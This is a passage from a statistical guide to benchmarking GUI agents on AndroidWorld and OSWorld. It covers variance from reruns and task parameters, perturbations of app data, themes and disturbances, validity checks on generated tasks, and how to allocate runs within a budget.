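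The ± 1.8 measures how repeatable the agent is on those 50 tasks. It does not include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which for 50 tasks drawn at random would be about 4.6 percentage points for the rate of full completion and a little less for the score with partial credit.

Aggarwal and colleagues selected the 50 tasks to match the pattern of results on 295 OSWorld tasks, so the 50 were not a random sample. They tested the selection method on nine agents, choosing the tasks for each agent without using its own results. The score on the 50 selected tasks differed from the score on all 295 by 2.2 points on average, compared with 4.0 for random draws balanced by difficulty. But with 49 tasks the same method was off by 4.4 points, and with 51 by 4.2. Adding or removing one task is unlikely to matter that much, so the 2.2 was probably luck. A safer estimate of the error is about 4 points,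 more than twice the ± 1.8.

### What reruns cannot show

Astra failed six of the 50 tasks in all five runs. Taken alone, five failures on one task are weak evidence, because the 95% Wilson interval for the success probability runs from 0 to 43%. But Astra had mixed results on only two of the 50 tasks, so a task that failed five times would very probably fail a sixth. A few reruns can look conclusive when an agent is this repeatable, but as with M3A's 20 failures, they don't show how the agent would do with other parameters.

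In the same study, Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the five runs with a faster connection, which returned screenshots within milliseconds instead of two to three seconds, sometimes before the app had finished drawing a dialog. The number of tasks with mixed results rose from two to five, which fits the idea that screen timing causes noise. Only five tasks failed every time, down from six, so at least one of the original six must have succeeded at least once. That task may have had a low chance of success with the slower connection too, which five runs can easily miss.

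Two OSWorld tasks went from 0% to 100% success when their instructions were rewritten. One asks the agent to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet, using information from Google Scholar. The new instruction named the columns, their order and the exact profile page. This removed some of the work, but the agent's success shows that it could fill in the row. The other task asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but its faulty check accepts only a list of exactly three. The agent failed all three runs with the original instruction and succeeded in all three when asked for three addresses. More reruns of the original task would only have made it seem more certain that the agent was incapable.

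On AndroidWorld, an evaluator can look for such cases by changing the task seed. Suppose an agent can enter 40% of the expenses the generator produces and always gets the same result on the same expense. It has a 60% chance of failing all five runs if they use one randomly generated expense, but only about an 8% chance if each run uses a different one.

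## Choosing what to vary and checking the generated tasks

Besides task parameters, an evaluator can vary other conditions that differ from one person's phone to another's: the data already in the app, the appearance of the screen, the screen on which the agent starts, and the disturbances that occur while it works.

| What varies | How it changes the required actions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
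| Task parameters | They set the goal, and with it the number and kind of steps | Deleting five calendar events takes more steps than deleting one |
| Data already in the app | It moves the target and surrounds it with similar items | In a list of 50 contacts, the agent may have to scroll to a name that would be in plain view in a list of three |
| Appearance | The steps mostly stay the same, but buttons move or look different | A larger font pushes the Save button off the screen |
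| Starting screen | It adds or removes steps at the beginning | An agent that starts on a payment app's settings page has to leave it before it can send money |
| Disturbances | They force extra steps in the middle | A permission request covers the form, and the agent has to dismiss it |

The categories overlap a little. In DigiWorld, "find the most recent transaction" has a different answer in every user's data, so changing the data also changes the task.

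An easy way to find the task parameters that matter is to complete the task by hand at the extremes of each parameter and write down the steps. Rawles and colleagues name three things to look for: elements that are out of view, the number of items to change, and the type and length of the input. A parameter that doesn't change the steps, such as a contact's first name, can usually be varied later.

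The AndroidWorld paper gives the average number of instances per template as "unlimited", so readers can't tell from it how many templates have only one, as the audio-recording task does. An evaluator can find out without running an agent by generating 50 sets of parameters for each template and counting the distinct ones. If a template produces only one distinct set, running it with a new task seed only adds another sample of run-to-run noise.

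### Appearance and text

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six small web apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. An evaluator can change the apps' look and content by editing a text file. The researchers gave seven agents 15 simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, in eight versions of the apps: the default, a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, a hard-to-read script font, a German translation, and versions with long, misleading or adversarial descriptions. Including some additional experiments, they did more than 10,000 runs.

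Kimi-VL, a small open model, had an average success rate of 4% to 63% depending on the version, but Ullrich and colleagues left out the tasks that an agent never solved in any version. This filter makes sense for testing whether the version matters, since a task with no successes can't show a difference. Over all the tasks, Kimi-VL's averages run from 2% to 29%. Its success rate is still about 15 times higher in the best version than in the worst, but the gap shrinks from 59 points to 27. The unfiltered figures are the better measure of how often Kimi-VL works.

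Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger agent, varied most on the task of forwarding a message. The paper's main text gives success rates from 20% with the dark theme to 75% in German, but the detailed results also include 100% with long descriptions, and a separate table puts the minimum at 0%, so the exact range is unclear. The number of runs is also small. Ullrich and colleagues mention three random seeds per task, although rates of 20% and 75% require at least five and four runs, respectively. One success in five runs and three in four are not significantly different (p = 0.21 by Fisher's exact test), and the same rates with twice as many runs would still fall just short of significance. This is also the most extreme of 15 results, and such extremes are usually partly due to chance.

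Averaged over all 15 tasks, Claude scored between 69% and 82%, depending on the version. Its results in the default version imply a run-to-run variance of about 0.1 per task, so with three runs per task the standard error of each average would be almost 5 points. If all eight versions were equally difficult, the best would still score about 14 points above the worst. Claude's actual range was 13 points, so these averages are no evidence that the version affected its success rate.

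The effect is much clearer for UI-TARS, which works from screenshots alone. It averaged 41% in the default version and 5% with the dark theme. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the lower contrast may be the cause, but their test of screen resolutions complicates that explanation. At 1920 × 1080 pixels, UI-TARS scored 69% by default and 6% with the dark theme. At 1280 × 720, it scored 63% and 61%. The dark theme greatly lowered the score only at the higher resolution, so an evaluator who tested one resolution could have concluded either that the theme was harmful or that it made little difference.

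The direction of an effect is also hard to predict. Qwen2.5-VL opened the requested page in 6% of runs with the default version and in every run when the apps contained misleading descriptions.

### Data that belongs to the user

Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, filled the same apps with content matched to different user profiles, then gave six open agents the same requests in each user's version. Success rates differed by up to 9.3 percentage points between users. The agents completed 48% to 54% of tasks overall, but succeeded for every user on only 17% to 26% of task types.

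That second figure falls with run-to-run noise, just as pass^k does. An agent with an 80% chance of success in every user's version would succeed for all five users on only 33% of tasks, even if the data made no difference. Repeated runs for each user would separate this noise from the effect of the data.

The results for individual steps give more specific evidence. Agents' success rate on steps was 7 to 15 percentage points lower on screens whose content depends on the user than on screens that are the same for everyone. The steps on the two kinds of screen are different, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty. But the errors fit the explanation, because agents often selected the wrong item. In a recording from a real phone, a user wanted to check the delivery status of an order, and the agent tapped the name of the shop instead of the "Track package" button.

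An evaluator can test for this fairly easily by keeping the instruction and target the same and adding similar items around the target. For example, if the task is to message Anna Lee, one version of the contact list could have no other Annas and another could have six.

### Disturbances during the run

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) puts a program between the Android emulator and the agent, and this program can interfere in 24 ways. Some disturbances, such as a larger font or a rotated screen, last for the whole run and belong under appearance in the table above. Others delay or drop the agent's actions, freeze the app, or interrupt with advertisements, permission requests and update prompts. Each of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks gets one of these disturbances, the same one for every agent.

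The six GUI-Owl models tested, which have 2 to 32 billion parameters, lost 13 to 25 percentage points. The largest of the newer models fell from 68% to 43%. A loss of 13 points is about 15 tasks, which is more than noise alone would likely cause.

Liu and colleagues give a wider range of losses, 13 to 36 points, for all eight of their agents. The 36-point loss is for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, whose undisturbed score they took from its developers' paper instead of measuring in the same set-up. For the other UI-TARS model, the results by category work out to a loss of only about 7 points. The range for the GUI-Owl models is more reliable because their disturbed and undisturbed scores came from the same test.

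In the logs, agents kept tapping a button's usual position after a display change had moved it, in extreme cases dozens of times. During the audio-recording task, GUI-Owl-32B responded to a fake security warning by opening the security settings and never returned to the recorder. Dropped and delayed actions did the least damage, because agents tend to repeat an action when the screen doesn't change.

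The evidence on single disturbances is much weaker. Message notifications cut the average success rate of the six GUI-Owl models from 73% to 13%, but judging from the percentages, only five tasks had this disturbance, and each agent attempted them once. Different tasks also had different disturbances, so an evaluator would have to try both notifications and advertisements on the same tasks to find out whether notifications do more harm.

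Disturbances also lower the success rates of newer models. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agent frameworks, six running GPT-5.5 and one running Claude Opus 4.8, on 207 web and phone tasks with 42 kinds of disturbance. They ran each task three times with the disturbance and three times without it. The disturbances reduced the share of tasks with at least one success by a relative 14% to 79%, depending on the framework.

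The step limit probably contributed to this. Wu and colleagues stopped every run after 10 steps, so spending two or three steps closing pop-ups could cause a failure even if the agent handled them correctly. Liu and colleagues allowed 20 times as many steps as a human needed. AndroidWorld usually allows about twice the human number, which is much closer to the stricter of these limits. An evaluator who adds disturbances there should raise the limit, or at least count the runs that failed only because they ran out of steps.

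Pass@3 can also hide a large loss of reliability. If an agent's chance of success on a task drops from 90% to 60%, its pass@3 falls only from 99.9% to 93.6%.

### Changing the app itself

Keeping the task and replacing the app takes the most work. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 templates and 52 Android apps, keeping the instruction, parameters and success condition the same. Eleven agents averaged 38.7% on the apps that AndroidWorld uses and 27.3% on other apps of the same type.

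Tran and colleagues conclude that a high AndroidWorld score doesn't mean an agent has learned the task in general. But the new apps could also be harder to use. A person completed every combination of task and app using the same six basic actions as the agents, which shows that the tasks were possible but not that they were equally easy. Comparing how many steps the person needed in each app would help settle this.

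Each new app needs its own code for setting up the task and checking the result, so for most evaluators it makes sense to vary the parameters and data first and to add a second app only if the agent has to work in more than one.

### Isolating one factor

When several things vary at once, the cause of a failure is unclear. An evaluator can find it by comparing runs that differ in only one respect. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) does this for the narrower skill of finding the right element on a web page, varying the page's appearance and the instruction separately.

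DigiWorld makes such comparisons possible for whole tasks. Each of its 15 apps has about ten sets of user data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens, which can be combined with the task parameters in any way that produces a valid task. D'Oro and colleagues pair configurations that differ in only one factor. For example, two configurations might have the same payment, account data and starting screen, but one has a light theme and the other a dark theme. They then average the absolute difference in success rate over all the pairs.

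| Factor that differs | Mean absolute shift for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| Task parameters | 0.186 |
| User data | 0.171 |
| Theme | 0.161 |
| Starting screen | 0.144 |

Claude's measured success rate differed by 16 percentage points on average when only the colours and fonts changed. This average ignores the sign of each difference, so chance variation between runs would keep it above zero even if the theme had no effect. For an agent that succeeds half the time in both configurations, the measured rates would differ by about 13 points on average with 20 runs on each, and by 31 points with three runs on each.

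The number of runs per configuration matters a lot, and the paper is inconsistent about it. It describes the main experiment as having 20 runs per configuration. The section on costs gives 7,740 runs per model, which is 20 for each of the 387 templates. If all 20 were on one configuration, there would be no pairs to compare. An appendix gives three runs per configuration and about 19,500 configurations across three models.

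In the same appendix, about 68% of configurations have 0% success and 32% have 100%, which leaves almost none with one or two successes out of three. Either the agents were extremely consistent across runs, or most configurations had a single run, which can only produce 0% or 100%. A single run per configuration would also roughly fit the reported 7,740 runs per model.

Twenty runs per configuration therefore seems unlikely. With three runs, noise could explain all four shifts in the table. Even an agent with a 90% success rate, whose results are much less noisy, would show an average shift of 15 points if the parameters had no effect.

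D'Oro and colleagues come close to the same conclusion in their appendix. They found that success rates varied between configurations of the same template with a standard deviation of about 0.19. They calculated that noise alone should produce about 0.28 with three runs, which leaves no variation to attribute to the configurations. They still used a true effect of about 0.05 in their simulations, and wrote that most of the variation between configurations comes from the agent's own randomness.

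The order of the four factors may still be informative. Task parameters had the largest shift in 11 of the 15 apps, but if all four factors had the same effect, each would come first in about four. This suggests that parameters matter more than the theme or the starting screen for this agent, unless the averages for parameters were based on fewer runs. We can't tell from these numbers how much more they matter.

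An evaluator using matched pairs can correct for noise. The simplest way is to split the runs on one configuration into two halves, with the same number of runs per half as in the real comparison, and calculate the shift between them. Both halves use the same configuration, so the average shift between them comes from noise.

Alternatively, the evaluator can work with squares. For two configurations with n runs each and measured success rates a and b, an unbiased estimate of the squared true difference is

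(a − b)² − [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (n − 1).

With 12 successes in 20 runs on one configuration and 8 in 20 on the other, the squared difference is 0.04 and the correction is about 0.025. Subtracting it leaves 0.015, which corresponds to a true difference of about 12 points instead of the measured 20. The estimate for a single pair is very uncertain and can be negative, so the evaluator should average the estimates from many pairs, including the negative ones, before taking the square root.

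### Three checks on every generated task

A program that combines parameters and data at random will sometimes produce a bad task. Before using a task, the evaluator should check that it is possible, fits the data in the app, and isn't already done. D'Oro and colleagues run these checks automatically on DigiWorld before they test any agent.

The program fills in some of the task details from the selected user's database so that the tasks fit the data. If a smart-home task refers to a room, for example, the program looks up a room in that user's home.

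To find out whether a task is possible, it tests four types of condition:

- The database has at least a certain number of entries, such as one account for the current user.
- It has enough entries that meet several criteria, such as two completed transactions.
- A number is high enough, such as a wallet balance that covers the transfer.
- It has no more than a certain number of entries. A task that adds an address may need fewer than three saved addresses, because the app limits how many it stores.

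Programmers write most of these conditions by hand, but the program adds some automatically. For example, if a task needs a room's identifier, the program requires the user to have at least one room.

Finally, the program runs the task's success check on the starting state, before the agent acts. If the check passes, the task is already done, so the program excludes that combination of task and user data.

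These tests check only the database, so they can miss other faults. A condition that requires at least one contact named Alice also accepts a list with two, even though "send $50 to Alice" is then ambiguous. The tests also can't detect a keyboard that covers the only button for saving the form, or a success check that rejects valid results.

A person should therefore complete a sample of the generated tasks, using the actions available to the agent. If 60 randomly chosen tasks have no faults, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the generated tasks are faulty. An "agent" that immediately declares the task finished without doing anything is also worth running. Each run takes little more than the set-up time, and any success needs an explanation.

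Both tests are particularly useful for sweeps on AndroidWorld. Its set-up code prevents many faults, but D'Oro and colleagues point out that the benchmark has no automatic check of all the tasks its generator can produce. Faults that appear only with unusual seeds may have gone unnoticed because seed 30 is the default.

Some tasks are deliberately set up so that they are already done at the start. Rawles and colleagues found that agents can struggle when they only have to confirm that a setting is correct, such as WiFi being on. An agent that taps the switch without checking it first would turn WiFi off. These tasks are worth keeping, but in a separate group, because an agent that does nothing will pass them all.

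### What faulty tasks do to the score

A perfect agent scores 90% if 10% of the task instances are impossible, and an agent that does nothing scores 5% if 5% of them are already complete at the start.

With both faults in the same test, 85% of the instances are valid. An agent that succeeds on 60% of valid instances and leaves the already finished ones alone scores 0.85 × 60% + 5% = 56%. One that succeeds on 90% scores 81.5%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between them is 25.5 points instead of 30.

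Faulty tasks can also make a parameter seem to affect success when it doesn't. Suppose an agent handles transfers of any size, but the generator pairs some large transfers with accounts that can't cover them. The agent will fail more often on large amounts, and an evaluator who groups the results by amount will conclude that it has trouble with large numbers. Before attributing a failure to a parameter value, someone should try to complete a few of the failed instances by hand.

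Excluding the impossible combinations can make other account data vary with the transfer amount. Large transfers are then tested only on users with enough money, whose accounts may also have longer transaction histories, which could make the app harder to navigate. To isolate the effect of the amount, the evaluator should compare small and large transfers in the same accounts, all with enough money to cover both. Alternatively, the evaluator can adjust the balance to suit the transfer and leave the rest of the data alone, much as AndroidWorld creates the file that it asks the agent to delete.

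### Which values to draw

The distribution of parameters also affects the score. Suppose an agent can delete up to three files 95% of the time, four to six files 70% of the time, and seven to nine files 30% of the time. Its success rate depends on how often each number comes up:

| How the evaluator picks the number of files | 1–3 files | 4–6 files | 7–9 files | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
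| Uniformly | 33% | 33% | 33% | 65% |
| As a typical user might | 80% | 15% | 5% | 88% |
| Only hard values | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30% |

All three results are correct, but they answer different questions.

The uniform distribution is a good choice for exploring because it covers every value without assuming anything about users, and other laboratories can reproduce it easily. However, the average score it gives is somewhat arbitrary. Extending the range to 20 files, for example, would probably lower the score even if the agent hadn't changed.

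Realistic values are the right choice for predicting how often the agent will succeed in use, but it is hard to find out which values are realistic. Ullrich and colleagues made a start by testing three popular fonts, three popular colour schemes and three additional widely used languages. GPT-4o with a text description of the screen completed every to-do task in every version. UI-TARS had trouble only with one font, Roboto, where it completed a third of the tasks. There were just three tasks, so that may be a single success. These effects are less dramatic than those of other variations in the main test, such as adversarial descriptions, which most users will rarely meet.

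Recordings of real use are more realistic still, but nobody controls what happens in them. Park and colleagues analysed phone recordings from 83 users and found that agents scored about 5 points lower on screens with labels unique to one user. The tasks on those screens also differed, so they built their controlled test.

Deliberately hard values are best for finding weaknesses, because they expose rare failures without hundreds of easy runs. The resulting score doesn't predict success in real use, where such values may be rarer. In the test by Liu and colleagues, every task had a disturbance, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B's success rate fell from 57% to 37%. If comparable disturbances occurred in 10% of real tasks, its overall success rate would fall by only 2 points.

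One set of runs can serve more than one of these purposes if the evaluator saves the parameters with each result. In the file example, the evaluator can calculate all three averages from the three success rates, and can calculate a new one if it later turns out that users delete seven or more files a fifth of the time. Reweighting works only for values that the sweep included, so a sweep that stops at three files can't be reweighted to cover nine. It also requires enough runs in each group, which the evaluator can guarantee by fixing the number per group in advance.

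## How many task instances and how many repeats to run

An evaluator with time for 20 runs of a template can run 20 different task instances once each, one instance 20 times, or something in between. In the example below, this choice changes the standard error of the measured success rate (roughly, its typical distance from the true rate) by a factor of four.

### The variance of a template's success rate

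Suppose the evaluator draws I instances at random and runs the agent R times on each. Let σ² be the variance of p(θ) between instances (the parameter effect), and let ν be the average of p(1 − p) (the run-to-run noise).

On one instance, the average of R runs varies around that instance's p with variance p(1 − p)/R. Over all instances, this comes to ν/R on average. The instance's p also varies around the template's true rate μ, with variance σ². The measured rate on one random instance therefore has variance σ² + ν/R, and averaging over I independent instances divides that by I:

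Var(estimate) = σ²/I + ν/(I × R)

Adding repeats reduces only the second term, while adding instances reduces both. For a fixed total of T = I × R runs, the variance is (Rσ² + ν)/T, which grows with R whenever the parameters affect the success rate. The best R is therefore 1 if new instances require no extra resources.

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for software-repair agents in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*. They rewrote each code repository in 20 random ways that left its behaviour unchanged, and ran the agent once on each version. With one run per instance, every run is an independent trial with success probability μ, so the ordinary standard error of a proportion, √(μ(1 − μ)/I), needs no adjustment.

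This invented example is loosely based on the expense form that M3A failed on. Half of the expense categories are visible when the form opens, and the agent succeeds on those 90% of the time. The other half are off-screen, and the agent never succeeds on them. The true success rate is 45%, σ² is 0.45² = 0.2025, and ν is half of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.045.

| How the evaluator spends 20 runs | Variance from parameters | Variance from noise | Standard error |
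| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 instance, 20 runs | 0.2025 | 0.00225 | 45 points |
| 5 instances, 4 runs each | 0.0405 | 0.00225 | 21 points |
| 10 instances, 2 runs each | 0.0203 | 0.00225 | 15 points |
| 20 instances, 1 run each | 0.0101 | 0.00225 | 11 points |
| 10 visible and 10 hidden instances, 1 run each | 0 | 0.00225 | 5 points |

The noise contributes the same amount in every row because it depends only on the total number of runs, so all of the improvement comes from the parameters.

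With five instances and four runs each, an evaluator who treats the 20 runs as independent will calculate a standard error of about 11 points when the real one is 21. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show the same mistake in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct method gave 7.3. Adding more repeats steadily reduced the incorrect standard error but barely changed the correct one, because there were still only 20 tasks.

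### When repeats are worth the money

On AndroidWorld, new parameters add almost no work, because the program draws them instantly and has to reset the phone before every run anyway. But an instance can take a lot of work if somebody has to write it, build its starting state or check by hand that it can be completed.

Let s be the cost of preparing an instance and r the cost of a run. A budget B then pays for I = B/(s + Rr) instances, and the variance is

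(σ² + ν/R)(s + Rr)/B.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on R: σ²rR, which grows with R, and νs/R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

R* = √((ν/σ²) × (s/r)).

In the expense example, ν/σ² is 0.22, so R* is 0.47 × √(s/r). R has to be a whole number, and two runs per instance are better than one only if s/r is greater than 2σ²/ν, which is 9 here. If preparing an instance uses as much of the budget as ten runs, two runs per instance are the best choice, but the variance is only about 1% lower than with one.

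Clinical trials involve the same trade-off, with patients in place of task instances and measurements in place of runs. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* applies an equivalent formula to them. In its example, each patient costs 60 and each measurement costs 10. The cheapest adequate trial takes four measurements per patient and costs 8,400. Taking three measurements raises the total to 8,640 and taking five raises it to 8,580, so being off by one adds less than 3%.

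*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports both variances for 16 language models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. For the median model, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% compared with a single run per problem. In general, repeats can narrow the interval by at most 1 − 1/√(1 + ν/σ²), which is about 10% in the expense example. Doubling the number of instances narrows it by 29% for any agent.

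In the OSWorld results compared earlier, noise made up between 7% and 29% of the total variance. If the aim is to estimate success on other tasks of the same kind, repeats could therefore narrow the interval by at most 4% to 16%. Some agents are much noisier. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, differences between tasks accounted for only 30% of the variance for one model and 77% for another. For the first model, unlimited repeats could narrow the interval by 45%. Even for such a noisy agent, a fresh instance is at least as useful as a repeat if both take the same resources.

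### Sampling each group separately

The last row of the table has the lowest standard error because the evaluator fixed the mix of categories at ten visible and ten not visible. In 20 random draws, the number of visible categories averages 10, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Each extra visible category raises the expected score by 4.5 points, so leaving the mix to chance causes an error of about 10 points by itself.

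A sweep of this kind starts with a list of the parameter values that change what the agent has to do. For the expense template, the list could simply be "category visible" and "category hidden". For the note-editing template, it would be the three kinds of edit. The evaluator runs each group separately, draws all the other parameters at random within it, and then combines the groups:

estimate = Σ w_g p̂_g

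variance = Σ w_g² × p_g(1 − p_g)/n_g

Here w_g is the share of group g in the population of interest, p_g its true success rate, p̂_g its measured rate and n_g its number of runs, each on a new instance. The weights can come from the generator or from real use. If users choose hidden categories only 20% of the time, the example agent's success rate is 0.8 × 90% = 72%. The same 20 runs then give a standard error of about 8 points instead of 5, because the visible group has more weight.

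Grouping expenses by something irrelevant, such as whether the name starts with a vowel, does little harm, since the standard error stays at about 11 points. An evaluator who thinks of the right groups only after 20 random runs can still sort the results into those groups and reweight them. If both groups have a reasonable number of runs, this works almost as well as grouping in advance.

The results should list the worst group separately. "45%, and 0 out of 10 when the category is hidden" is much more useful than "45%", even though the true success rate in that group could be as high as 28% (the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval). With many small groups, however, one is likely to look bad by chance. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time in each of ten groups and gets five runs in each, there is an 83% chance that at least one group will score 40% or lower. Before reporting the worst group,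 the evaluator should rerun it on new instances and report the new result.

### Pairwise sweeps for templates with many parameters

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with two values each make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to sample separately. Software testers often handle the same problem with covering arrays, which are sets of tests that include every combination of values for any two parameters at least once. This is called pairwise testing.

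Suppose an evaluator wants to vary the category, the length of the note and the colour theme of the expense app. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Category | Note | Theme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | visible | short | light |
| 2 | visible | long | dark |
| 3 | hidden | short | dark |
| 4 | hidden | long | light |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. The savings grow with the number of parameters, and six tests are enough for ten two-valued parameters. Free tools such as PICT and ACTS generate the arrays and can leave out impossible combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with four parameters, two with three values and two with two, in which nine tests cover all the valid pairs, compared with 36 combinations before exclusions.

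The method relies on the finding, cited in that study, that software failures usually involve only one or two parameters. That finding comes from ordinary programs and may not hold for GUI agents. One of the failures described earlier does fit the pattern. The dark theme hurt UI-TARS badly at one screen resolution and hardly at all at another, and a pairwise sweep over themes and resolutions might have caught this. But the four tests above would miss a failure that occurs only when a hidden category, a long note and a dark theme are combined.

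The number of tests also depends on how the evaluator defines the parameters. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, points out that covering every pair of values saves no tests when there are only two broad factors, because every pair is then a full combination. An evaluator with ten appearances and ten data sets would need 100 tests. Splitting appearance into theme, font size and language, and the data into the number of items and their similarity, can cover every pair with far fewer tests.

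Ordinary software usually gives the same result each time, so one test per row of the array is enough. But an agent that fails on a pair of values 40% of the time will pass a single test more often than not. Each row therefore needs several runs, preferably with new values for the parameters the array leaves free, such as the expense's name. As with other systematic sweeps, the average over the rows doesn't estimate μ, so the evaluator still needs a random or grouped sample to measure how often failures happen.

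### From one template to the whole suite

With one run per template, the score on a single template is either 0% or 100%. The average over 116 templates is far more accurate because lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel out. If every template in AndroidWorld had the same variance as the expense example, the standard errors would be:

| Task seeds, one run per template on each | Total runs | Standard error for one template | Standard error for the suite |
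| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 116 | 50 points | 4.6 points |
| 3 | 348 | 29 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 1,160 | 16 points | 1.5 points |
| 21 | 2,436 | 11 points | 1.0 point |

So a single seed supports a rough conclusion about the suite, but almost none about an individual task. Reducing the suite's standard error to 1 point takes about 21 seeds. Rerunning the suite on seed 30 can't reduce it that far, because even unlimited repeats would leave an error of 4.2 points from using only one set of parameters.

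The assumed variance is close to the maximum possible, so most agents need fewer seeds. Six are enough for an agent that succeeds 93% of the time, as in Midscene's test, because the average variance of its outcomes per template can't exceed 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.065.

Lucky and unlucky draws also need to be independent to cancel out across templates. AndroidWorld draws the parameters of each template separately, so getting a hard expense in one template doesn't make a hard text message more likely in another. If a benchmark instead picked one colour theme per seed and used it for every template, an agent that struggles with dark themes would do worse across the whole suite whenever the seed picked a dark one. Three seeds would then give only three draws of the theme, no matter how many templates there are.

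### What the runs cost

Aggarwal and colleagues recorded what current agents cost to run on OSWorld and on OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. A selection of their results, with the reasoning effort in brackets:

| Agent | Benchmark | Score | Model cost per run | Time per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (low) | OSWorld | 61.8% | $0.01 | 74 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | OSWorld | 91.6% | $0.11 | 127 s |
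| GPT-6 Astra (low) | OSWorld | 90.8% | $0.53 | 90 s |
| Kimi K3 (max) | OSWorld | 89.6% | $0.50 | 444 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | OSWorld 2.0 | 59.9% | $2.91 | 34 min |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | OSWorld 2.0 | 75.0% | $7.39 | 15 min |

The times leave out preparing the virtual machine and checking the result, and the costs cover only the model.

If AndroidWorld tasks cost about as much and take about as long as OSWorld tasks, 20 runs of one template, one after another, would cost $2 and take 42 minutes with Gemini 3.8 Flash, or $11 and 30 minutes with GPT-6 Astra. The 2,436 runs needed for a 1-point standard error would cost about $260 and take 86 hours on one emulator with Flash, or about $1,300 and 61 hours with Astra. With ten emulators, either model would take less than nine hours. At Astra's price and speed on OSWorld 2.0, the same number of runs would cost about $18,000 and take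 26 days on one machine.

Running tasks in parallel makes large sweeps practical. D'Oro and colleagues say that 7,740 runs of one model take a few hours when split across many containers.

Lowering the reasoning effort doesn't always save money. Gemini 3 Flash Preview cost $0.59 per OSWorld task at medium effort but $1.40 at low effort, because it repeated unsuccessful actions and needed many more steps. It also scored much lower at low effort, so an evaluator who used that setting would in effect be testing a different agent.

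The best number of repeats also depends on the price of a run. Suppose checking each instance takes $2 worth of a person's time. With the variances from the expense example, the formula gives R* = 2 for an agent that costs $0.11 per run, but a single run per instance is clearly best for an agent that costs $7.39 per run. If several agents share the same instances, the checking cost per agent falls, which is another reason to run fewer repeats.

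### A pilot to estimate the two variances

An evaluator who runs each instance once doesn't need a pilot to choose the number of instances. The variance μ(1 − μ) is at most 0.25, so the standard error is at most 10 percentage points with 25 random instances and at most 5 with 100. A pilot can show whether repeats are worthwhile and whether the template has groups that should be sampled separately.

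Suppose the evaluator of the expense template draws ten instances and runs each twice. Four succeed both times, five fail both times and one has mixed results. The formulas for a crossed design give 0.05 for the noise and 0.22 for the parameter effect, a ratio of about 0.23, so repeats won't help much. Screenshots from the five instances that failed twice would also show that each needed a hidden category. The evaluator could then reach a standard error of 5 points with about 18 runs, nine with a hidden category and nine without, instead of roughly 100 random ones.

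Recommendations on the size of a pilot vary. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem gave a useful estimate of how much repeats could help. More runs improved the estimate only slightly, because most of the error came from the limited number of problems. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the between-task share of variance settled after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks, and only after 32 or more on complex reasoning tasks. Two or three runs are enough for choosing between one repeat and three, because the variance curve is flat near its minimum. Publishing the between-task share as a result calls for the higher counts that Mustahsan and colleagues reported.

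For a whole suite, a good pilot is two seeds per template and two runs per seed. Four runs are too few to measure any one template well, but averaging over 116 templates gives a decent estimate of both variances. At the OSWorld prices above, those 464 runs would cost about $50 with Gemini 3.8 Flash or $250 with GPT-6 Astra. This design also reruns each seed, which the three-seed test of M3A did not do.

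### Spending more runs where results vary

After a pilot, the evaluator can give extra runs to the groups or tasks with the least predictable outcomes. For a fixed total, the best number of runs for a group is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its outcomes. In the expense example, every run would go to visible categories, because the agent always fails on hidden ones. That is sensible only if the evaluator already knows this. An agent that succeeds a third of the time can fail both runs of a two-run pilot, which gives an estimated standard deviation of zero, so every group should keep a minimum number of runs.

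*JustRUA (2026)*, a study of GPT-6 agents that operate robots, used extra layouts of the objects only for tasks with inconsistent results. The score on a single layout was often unreliable, so the researchers used four layouts for 23 of the 42 tasks. In earlier rounds, each of these 23 had produced both successes and failures, including a low partial score. The other 19 tasks kept one layout. The resulting 111 runs gave a more stable overall score than three runs of every task, which would have taken 126. Each task still counted equally in the average. However, the researchers chose the 23 tasks using results from one default set-up, and a different agent might be inconsistent on other tasks.

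Extra runs can bias the measured success rate if the decision to do them depends on earlier results. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on an instance, and the evaluator runs it twice, then twice more only if the first two results differ. The success rate over all runs on the instance will average about 85%, because the test stops with a perfect score after two successes much more often than it stops with a zero after two failures.

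*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) avoids this by fixing the weights of the pilot and the later runs in advance. The pilot may determine how many later runs a task gets, but not how much they count. Every task then needs at least one later run. A simpler solution is to use the pilot only for planning and leave it out of the final score, which discards little data if the pilot is small.

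### When to stop

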